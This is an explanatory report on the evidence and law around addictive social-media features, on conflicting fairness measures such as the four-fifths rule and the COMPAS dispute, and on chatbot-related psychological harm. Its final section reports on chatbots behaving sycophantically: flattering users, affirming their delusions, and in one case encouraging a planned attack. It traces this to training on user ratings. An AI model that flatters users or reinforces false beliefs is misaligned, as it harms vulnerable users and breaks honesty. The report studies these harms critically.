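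Participants also know whether they have quit, and those who expect to feel better may say they do. The effects in the largest studies are so small that expectations could account for some or all of them. But studies that pay individuals to quit could also understate the benefits of everyone quitting together, because a person who quits Instagram while their friends stay may feel left out. In a study of American college students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, the average user wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed on it, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university to leave.

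These experiments all remove an entire platform, including users' friends and favourite videos, so they can't show which feature is at fault. Experiments on single features are smaller and usually measure time spent. When Brennan Schaffner and colleagues had 76 Netflix users turn off autoplay, the users watched less each day and in shorter sessions. In a 2019 study of notifications, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues found that people who received them in three batches a day felt less stressed, but those who received none felt more anxious about missing something. There is reasonable evidence that some features increase use, but very little that any one of them causes mental illness.

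### The dispute over teenagers

The Los Angeles case and most new laws concern young people, but the largest experiments were done with adults. Researchers therefore argue about teenagers mainly from surveys and trends.

The psychologist Jean Twenge, in *iGen* (2017) and later work, and Haidt, in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), blame smartphones and social media for a sharp decline in teenagers' mental health. In a US government survey, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds with a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 9% in 2012 to about 21% in 2021. Girls fared worse than boys and used social media more heavily. Haidt argues that the harm is collective, because even a teenager without an account suffers when everyone else's social life has moved online.

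The timing fits, but many other things changed in those years, including how often American doctors screened teenagers for depression. In the same survey, the share fell to about 15% by 2024, although teenagers had not stopped using social media. The drop shows how risky it is to infer a cause from a trend, but it doesn't refute Haidt and Twenge, since the pandemic may have pushed up the 2021 figure.

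In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at the University of Oxford, published an analysis of surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers in Britain and the United States. They reported that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being, not much more than eating potatoes did. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that this average hid the problem because it combined boys with girls and social media with television. Haidt puts the correlation for girls and social media at roughly 0.15 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 would explain 4% of the differences, ten times Orben and Przybylski's figure.

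The two sides disagree less about the data than about which comparison to make. Haidt and Twenge are right that a parent asking about a daughter's Instagram account learns little from an average that includes television. But even a correlation of 0.2 does not show that social media causes mental health problems. In a review of Haidt's book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers pointed out that young people who already have such problems may use social media more or differently. She also worries that the campaign will distract attention from other causes of teenagers' distress.

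The best evidence for Haidt's side that does not rely on surveys of this kind comes from Facebook's early history. The site opened to American colleges one at a time between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who had it with students who did not yet. Its arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The students were young, and whole campuses joined together, so the study captures some of the collective effects that other experiments miss. But the Facebook of 2004 had no infinite scroll, autoplay or news feed, so those features cannot explain any harm it did to students.

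In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. But the committee described possible harms as well as benefits, and called for industry standards and better research. Effects may differ with age. A 2022 study by Orben and colleagues linked heavier social media use to lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15, but not at most other ages.

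Trials with children are rare. In one Danish trial, 89 families gave up most of their leisure screen time for two weeks or carried on as usual. Children in the families that cut back had noticeably fewer emotional and social difficulties, by about half a standard deviation. But parents reported these difficulties knowing which group they were in. Parents also cut back along with their children, so more time together may explain the improvement. In Bradford, England, Orben and colleagues have planned a trial of social media limits with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, which should provide much better evidence.

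### Rules on features

Lawmakers have made rules without waiting for that evidence. None of the rules below defines addiction as a condition of a person or requires proof that a particular user became ill.

| Rule | Features it names | What an authority has to show |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Recommender systems and service design in general | A very large platform failed to assess or reduce a risk properly |
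| Proposed DFA, Article 17 | Autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions | Users cannot switch the feature off |
| Proposed EU KIDS Act, Article 9 | Autoplay, endless feeds, some notifications and rewards | The design is intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors |
| New York and California feed laws | Personalised feeds and night-time notifications | A minor received them without a parent's consent |

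In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommender system broke the Digital Services Act. According to EUbusiness, the Commission thinks that constant rewards put users' brains into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok's risk assessment ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss.

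The Commission has to show that there was a risk for TikTok to assess, but not that TikTok made anyone ill. Hours of use at night are relevant to that risk, though they don't distinguish compulsive users from those who enjoy the videos. TikTok rejected the Commission's finding, which was still preliminary when *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) described it in late September. The European Commission (2026) has also opened proceedings over addictive design on Instagram and Facebook.

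Two proposals from autumn 2026 would replace such case-by-case arguments with rules about named features. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) describes them as the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would protect adults as well as children, mostly by requiring companies to provide an off switch. The proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, so consumer law can apply even when nobody buys anything. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, breaking the rule would be unfair per se, like using a blacklisted dark pattern.

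The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for EDRi, it rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She notes that 58% of respondents to the public consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. These respondents are unlikely to be typical consumers, because they chose to answer a consultation and already wanted new rules. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had proposed that features that encourage people to spend time or money be off by default, and that some addictive designs be presumed unfair unless proved otherwise.

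Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment gives some idea of what an off switch could achieve. Voluntary limits cut use by 16%, about half the amount that the researchers' model attributed to self-control problems. But the researchers had introduced participants to the tool, and a switch that companies can hide in a menu would probably reduce use by less.

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, is stricter. As Galissaire explains, Article 9 would forbid social media and video platforms from encouraging compulsive or excessive use by minors, whether that is the purpose or a likely effect. It lists autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to draw minors back, and rewards that users lose if they stay away. The protections would apply to all users unless the company has established that they are over 18. Someone will still have to decide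 when use becomes "excessive", which is the old cut-off problem, but a regulator may be able to avoid it by pointing to a listed feature.

The proposal would also bar children under 15 from opening their own accounts on most social media and video platforms. Parents could set up "mini accounts" for 13- and 14-year-olds, with a limit of one hour a day (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Like the Asian gaming curfews, the limit would apply to every child of that age.

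The proposed age limit would cover services with certain risky characteristics, including a design that encourages heavy use. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* ("The planned EU KIDS Act"), observes that every large platform has at least one of these characteristics, so in practice the limit would apply to all large platforms. The Commission itself could also extend the list of characteristics. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal.

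In *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking*, Marsh (2026) argues that the Commission decided to limit children's access before looking for evidence, though Marsh does not oppose such limits. To support age limits, the Commission's impact analysis cites a survey in which 54% of parents and 45% of teenagers chose them as one of the most effective measures, but it omits that 48% of teenagers chose better enforcement of existing rules. The Commission mentions evidence that Australia's ban has had limited impact, yet asserts that European age checks will be hard to get around. It also claims that LGBTQ+ children and others who might lose support online would benefit overall because they would see less hate speech. Marsh warns that if this is wrong, a correction may have to wait for a review in 2030.

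Two 2024 laws, New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, define an "addictive feed" without mentioning addiction. With some exceptions, a feed is addictive if it selects or ranks users' posts using data about the viewer or their device. Companies need a parent's consent to show a minor such a feed or to send a minor certain notifications at night. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law but blocked its requirement to hide like counts by default.

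The definition closely resembles that of an "opaque algorithm" in the failed Filter Bubble Transparency Act. American legislators have thus cited two harms, narrow information and compulsive use, as reasons to restrict the same kind of ranking. There is some evidence that personalised ranking increases use, since people whom researchers moved to chronological feeds in 2020 spent less time on Facebook and Instagram. But the definition leaves out infinite scroll and autoplay, the features at the centre of Kaley's case. Under either law, a platform could give a child an endless chronological feed of autoplaying videos without the feed counting as addictive.

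## Algorithmic discrimination: measures that conflict

Discrimination was illegal long before employers used software to screen job applicants. Legislators had to define addictive feeds from scratch, but for hiring tools they could borrow a legal test and a numerical threshold from American civil rights law. Algorithmic discrimination means that an automated system treats people worse because of their race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, or leaves a group that shares such a characteristic worse off without good reason. Most disputes are about the second part of this definition. Researchers can measure "worse off" in several ways, and a system that does well on one measure may have to do badly on another.

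### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court reviewed a power company's requirements that workers have a high-school diploma and pass two general tests to get its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. The Court held that such requirements are illegal whatever the employer intended. Congress wrote this doctrine, called disparate impact, into employment law in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

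A disparate impact case can have three steps. The worker must first show that a practice excludes one group disproportionately. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by pointing to a less exclusionary alternative that would have served the employer as well and that the employer refused to adopt.

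In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), published a rule of thumb for the first step. The agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). In an example from Raghavan and Kim (2026), 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants are selected. The ratio is 67/90, or 74%, so the practice fails the four-fifths test.

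The ratio can mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. An employer that passes 98% of one group and 99% of another has a ratio of 99%, yet it rejects the first group twice as often. An employer that hires three of 200 women and four of 200 men has a ratio of 75%, and one more woman would have closed the gap. Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies can disregard a low ratio based on small numbers and can act on a higher one if the difference is significant.

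Raghavan and Kim describe how computer scientists have adopted the ratio as a test of whether a model complies with the law. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) calls it a general convention in fairness research. But in law, a low ratio is only a reason to examine the practice more closely, and an employer with a good justification can still win the case.

### The dispute over COMPAS

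The best-known argument about measuring algorithmic discrimination concerned COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores and searched public records for rearrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and gives results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

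| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Lower risk, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those scored as higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the two middle rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a higher-risk score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have had a low score.

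Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row, which shows that roughly the same share of defendants labeled higher-risk in each group were later arrested, so a judge could read the label the same way for both. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this standard predictive parity. A closely related standard, calibration, requires each score to correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Other researchers found that COMPAS roughly met it too.

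ProPublica replied that Northpointe was describing the test as its customers, mainly judges, saw it. The test looked very different to defendants whom the program had wrongly marked as future criminals.

Some of the technical objections to ProPublica's analysis did not matter much. Critics thought a cut-off of 5 was too low, but when ProPublica raised it to 8, the gap in false positives grew to about three to one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the reporters built their dataset had raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the positive predictive values, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

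A more serious problem is that both sides treated a new arrest as a new crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, some of the gap in base rates comes from policing. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate how often Black defendants commit crimes.

### Why both standards cannot hold

Chouldechova showed that the gap in COMPAS's error rates was a mathematical consequence of meeting Northpointe's standard when the base rates differ. For any yes-or-no prediction,

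FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. Suppose a program has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of group A and 30% of group B will reoffend.

| Number of people | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
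| Correctly flagged (60% of those who will reoffend) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (40% of everyone flagged) | 200 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = about 17% |

The program misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the same share of flagged people reoffend in each (equal positive predictive value, or PPV). Yet a person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so it has more correct flags and, because PPV is equal, more wrong ones too. Those wrong flags are spread over fewer people, since group A has fewer members who do not reoffend.

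Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A calibrated score can give reoffenders the same average in both groups, and non-reoffenders the same average in both groups, only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This holds whether a program or a person assigns the scores, so a judge who estimated risk without COMPAS would face the same conflict.

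Which standard matters more depends partly on what happens to people with high scores, and the proofs don't settle the question. If those people go to jail, a false positive deprives someone of their liberty, and ProPublica's complaint is strong. Some agencies instead use risk scores to offer help, and then the people who lose out are those whose scores are wrongly low.

A court could equalise the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. With one cut-off, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the cut-off for the second group raises its rate to 26.9%, nearly equal to the first group's. But this helps nobody in the first group, flags almost three times as many innocent people in the second, and by Chouldechova's formula reduces the second group's PPV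 from 68.5% to about 54%. The remedy would probably also be illegal in American hiring, because in 1991 Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race.

Another response is to accept small differences. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers found many models that nearly met the conflicting standards at once. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that this is possible only when the base rates are fairly close or predictions are very good. With Broward County's base rates, and the PPV and FNR from the example above, the false positive rates would be about 42% and 26%, a gap few people would call small.

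A group's base rate can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that both standards can hold when people adjust their behaviour to the rule that will be used to judge them. By Chouldechova's formula, an imperfect rule can meet both standards only if the groups end up with equal base rates. This result gives little help to a judge deciding on today's defendants.

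Equal selection rates, the ideal behind the four-fifths rule, conflict with both of the other standards when base rates differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) notes that researchers had found such conflicts in educational and employment tests by the 1970s. It also proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because if the groups' data differ in any way, some further comparison will reveal a difference. But if two groups of applicants differed in their postcodes or favourite sports, most people would want to know whether the difference affected anyone before calling it unfair.

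### New York City's bias audits

New York City chose the selection-rate measure. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate in its set. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The combinations can reveal disparities that don't appear for sex or race alone. Suppose a tool advances 20 of 100 white men, 40 of 100 white women, 40 of 100 Black men and 20 of 100 Black women. The ratios for sex and for race are all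 1.0, but the ratio for Black women is 0.5.

The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish that 0.5 and keep using the tool. The audit does not cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer without enough data of its own can rely on test data.

The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC when it began applying the law to AI, regards this as the central question about any screening device in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. New York requires the numbers from the first step of a disparate impact case but nothing from the second. Error rates would be hard to add because employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have performed.

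A good ratio can also be misleading. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who adjusted hiring data so that the groups had equal base rates. Traditional measures then suggested parity, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name.

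Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers have not necessarily broken the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule other evidence, and employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets any of these conditions. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer that has published nothing is exempt or is ignoring the law.

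In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city was enforcing the law poorly. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied heavily on complaints, but the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

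### Laws without a number

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Companies that developed or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from it, and those that used the AI would also have had to do regular impact assessments. The act specified no ratio or error rate. In December 2025 President Trump claimed, in an executive order against state AI laws, that Colorado's act might force models to produce false results to avoid a differential impact. Equalising selection rates might make a company's scores less accurate, but the act covered only unlawful impacts, and disparate impact law allows an employer to keep a test it can justify.

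The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Companies will instead have to tell people when an automated system plays a significant part in such a decision, explain adverse decisions, and let people correct their data and ask for human review. As with the EU's rules on switching off profiled feeds, a regulator can check most of this without measuring the harm.

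The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems for recruitment, personal credit scoring and some police and court work as "high-risk". Their providers must examine training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps against them. They must also test the systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but the act doesn't name a fairness metric. A provider could presumably choose equal selection rates, equal error rates or calibration, and when base rates differ between groups, the choice could decide whether its system passes. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

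The US federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. In January 2025 the EEOC removed its guidance on hiring software from its website, including *Title VII and AI* (2023), which explained how existing law on adverse impact might apply to such software. That April a presidential order told agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact, including the 1978 guidelines, was unconstitutional. In July the Education Department dropped its own disparate impact rule, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

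The main argument in the June opinion, as the Justice Department summarised it, is that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. The worry has some basis, because an employer with a ratio of 74% might be tempted to favour the group selected less often. But the employer can also defend the test as job-related or find a better one, as the doctrine was meant to encourage. Burrows argues that disparate impact is one of the few existing protections against tools that reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain.

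The opinion does not change the statute or stop claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. In one private case, a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that a claim that screening tools from the software company Workday disadvantaged applicants over 40 could proceed as a nationwide collective action. New York's audits would not have revealed such a disadvantage because they do not cover age.

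The four-fifths rule may soon lose much of its official status. The EEOC has sent the White House, for review, a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though no final rule had appeared by the time of the National Law Review's account. In July the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the annual reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex. Without these reports, the agency would find it harder to spot disparities, and New York, which took its audit categories from them, might need a new source.

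### Stereotypes and erasure

Researchers say a system causes representational harm when it reinforces the subordination of a social group through stereotypes, demeaning language or erasure. They contrast this with allocative harm, the unequal distribution of things such as jobs and loans. A chatbot that always makes the engineer in a story a man causes representational harm. None of the hiring rules above would apply to it, because it has not refused anyone a job and there is no selection rate to calculate.

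*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 computing papers, and classed 104 as measures of representational harm and 198 as measures of allocative harm. Most of the representational harm measures examined a model or its outputs, and none examined how users interact with it. One type tests whether a model's internal representations link certain groups to certain words, and another counts how often each group appears in the results.

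Only 213 of the 791 measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of those papers discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Rismani and colleagues observe that practitioners then rely on judgement or on heuristics such as the four-fifths rule. But that rule was a guide to when an agency should investigate an employer's hiring, and there is no particular reason to use it to decide when a set of pictures becomes harmful.

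The review also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one part of a system to harm that users experienced. A bad score on one of these measures is therefore a sign of possible harm, but nobody can say how much harm to expect from it. The finding does not rule out representational harm, since the review covered computing papers, with a main search ending in August 2023, and psychologists may have studied the effects of stereotypes elsewhere.

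Discrimination is harder to measure in generative models because they have no fixed set of answers to compare. *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) describes three common approaches. One is to count how often a word such as "engineer" appears with "he" or "she", but this needs a standard for the right share of female engineers, which could be half or the share in the actual workforce. Another is to change the pronoun in a prompt and have a second model compare the answers, but the result then depends on that model's judgement. The third is to search the output for words on a list of offensive terms, which may penalise a text that quotes a slur to condemn it.

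Truong and colleagues propose defining unfairness before measuring it, by specifying the harm or benefit, the characteristics that should make no difference to it, and the reasons that justify treating people differently. Suppose a chatbot gives simpler medical advice to people who write in slang. The harm might be that the simpler advice leaves out information. Slang should make no difference, but a user's level of literacy might justify a simpler answer. In practice, slang and literacy are hard to separate because the chatbot may have to guess literacy from the way someone writes.

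People disagree about particular cases even when they have a definition. Nguyen and colleagues used workshops to test a definition under which speech counts as erasure only if it entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. Participants often judged "No straight people are allowed here" harmful but not erasure, because straight people are not at the bottom of such a hierarchy. They accepted a notice limiting an event to women, but considered it erasure when the notice added that trans women should stop invading women's spaces.

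Participants also thought that erasure could occur across many answers rather than in a single one. One of their scenarios was an AI system that kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples without asking what the user wanted. No single story is objectionable, so a benchmark that scores outputs one at a time would miss the problem. One participant said it would be erasure if the system still made the same assumption after 100 prompts. A benchmark could count the couples, but somebody would have to decide how many heterosexual couples out of 100 would count as a failure.

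## Psychological harm from chatbots: a category still being defined

A single compliment from a chatbot rarely hurts anyone, but critics worry about the effect of thousands over weeks or months. They use three overlapping terms for the danger. "AI psychosis" means the onset or worsening of psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, in people who use chatbots intensively. Emotional reliance is an attachment to a chatbot that causes distress or displaces other people. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

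A man who decides, after weeks of flattery, that his chatbot is conscious and in love with him fits all three. But they can also occur separately. A widow may talk to a chatbot every evening without believing anything false about it, and a model that praises a hopeless business plan is sycophantic even if the user doesn't take the praise seriously. Researchers can test a model for sycophancy without involving any users, whereas diagnosing psychosis requires examining the person.

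### Sycophancy and emotional reliance

Sycophancy has the firmest evidence. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated opinions back to them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues traced part of the cause to training. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to earn higher ratings. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) explains that raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, accurate or not. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) calls this a proxy failure. The rating stands in for what is good for the user, and flattery can raise the rating without helping the user.

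The word "sycophancy" reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of its release because it flattered users too much. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Worry about emotional reliance on chatbots dates back to the 1960s, when the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum noticed with alarm how readily people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. In 2022 Linnea Laestadius and colleagues used 582 posts from a Reddit forum to describe emotional dependence on Replika, a companion app. Some users felt they had to look after the chatbot's needs as well as their own. OpenAI used the term "emotional reliance" in a 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, on much thinner evidence. Its testers had seen people write messages to the model such as "This is our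 last day together".

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, describes a similar study of 318 Reddit posts by self-identified teenagers. They often started using companion chatbots for comfort or creative play, and some later reported obsessive use, lost sleep and falling marks. Forum posts are a good way to discover a harm, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because people who post about an app are unlikely to be typical users.

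### From a hypothesis to hospital records

The idea of "AI psychosis" began as a guess in August 2023, when the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who had no cases to report, published an editorial asking whether chatbots would generate delusions "in individuals prone to psychosis". According to *The Parallel Consultation*, his hypothesis was that the conversations seem realistic but few people understand the technology, which leaves room for paranoia. Østergaard had tried the chatbots himself and had a gut feeling that they were risky, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) credits the editorial with introducing "AI psychosis", but Østergaard's question was narrower than that label because it concerned only people who were already vulnerable.

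In spring 2025, journalists at *Rolling Stone* and the *New York Times* described people who had come to believe, through long conversations with ChatGPT, that they had a divine mission or had uncovered hidden truths. According to JCOTS, the *Times* alone documented more than 50 psychological crises within a year. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a Canadian group whose founder's uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, had collected almost 450 stories by June 2026.

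In July 2025, Østergaard published a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (Østergaard, 2025). He was confident that chatbots could cause delusions, but said his opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested the hypothesis.

Doctors then began to publish case reports. Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her she was not crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concluded that the chatbot was one of several factors and not the main cause. Chat logs are better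 evidence than a relative's memory because they record exactly what the chatbot wrote, but they can't show whether the person would have become ill anyway.

The first data from a whole psychiatric service came from Denmark in late 2025. Østergaard and two colleagues searched the records of 53,974 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. They found mentions in the notes of 126 patients, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. The most common possible harms were delusions (11 patients), suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

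In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. He considers it very rare for a chatbot to trigger psychosis in someone with no history of it.

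The two accounts are compatible. A chatbot may often feature in delusions that would have developed without it, and patients may not mention it unless a doctor asks. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* cites evidence that a disproportionate number of cases are first episodes of psychosis, but this does not settle whether chatbots caused them. Everyone who develops schizophrenia has a first episode, often in early adulthood, and journalists may prefer stories about people who were previously well.

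To find out whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would have to follow similar people who use them to different degrees and compare how many develop it. So far there is little research of any kind. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

### One name for several conditions

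Many psychiatrists and philosophers dislike the term "AI psychosis". In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) complain that it groups together conditions that doctors normally keep apart. They cite a 2025 paper that defined AI psychosis as the onset or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of AI. Under that definition, someone whose heavy chatbot use worsened their anxiety and insomnia would qualify, even if they had not lost touch with reality.

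Restricting the label to delusions about AI would not solve the problem. A person may believe the neighbours are spying on them because of schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, and each needs different treatment. Similarly, two people who both think their chatbot is a god may have different illnesses. Delusions about technology are also not new. In 1810 a doctor described James Tilly Matthews, a patient who believed a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him.

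Torous sees one real difference in that a chatbot actually replies and may agree with the delusion, whereas doctors can tell a patient that the television is not talking to them.

The proposed replacement terms address different problems. Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which doesn't imply a cause, and use "LLM-associated psychological destabilisation" for everything from a mild shift in beliefs to severe illness. Others suggest "AI-associated delusions", which fits the cases collected by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, those cases showed delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thinking. Dohnány and colleagues compare the process to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Nielsen and Osler object that the comparison suggests a chatbot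 can be psychotic.

Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux propose describing what the chatbot did instead of naming a new illness:

- As a catalyst, it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it.
- As an amplifier, it makes an existing illness worse, perhaps by keeping someone awake all night.
- As a co-author, it helps to develop a story that leads to risky acts. Their example is the young man who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged him.
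- As an object, it is what the delusion is about.

This is the most useful proposal because it shows what evidence each claim needs. A doctor can establish that a chatbot is the object of a delusion by asking the patient. To call it a catalyst, the doctor also needs some reason to think the patient would otherwise have stayed well. But the roles can overlap. For example, a chatbot that keeps someone awake with a story about their destiny is both an amplifier and a co-author.

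Defenders of an imprecise name say that it prompts action. Au Yeung and colleagues point to gaming disorder, which drew attention to problematic gaming, and hope that a recognised name would prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots. Even Nielsen and Osler accept that a provocative term puts pressure on companies. In December 2025, American state attorneys general wrote to AI companies that "sycophantic and delusional" AI was a danger to the public. They applied the word "delusional" to the software instead of the user, much as critics of addictive design had applied the language of addiction to the product.

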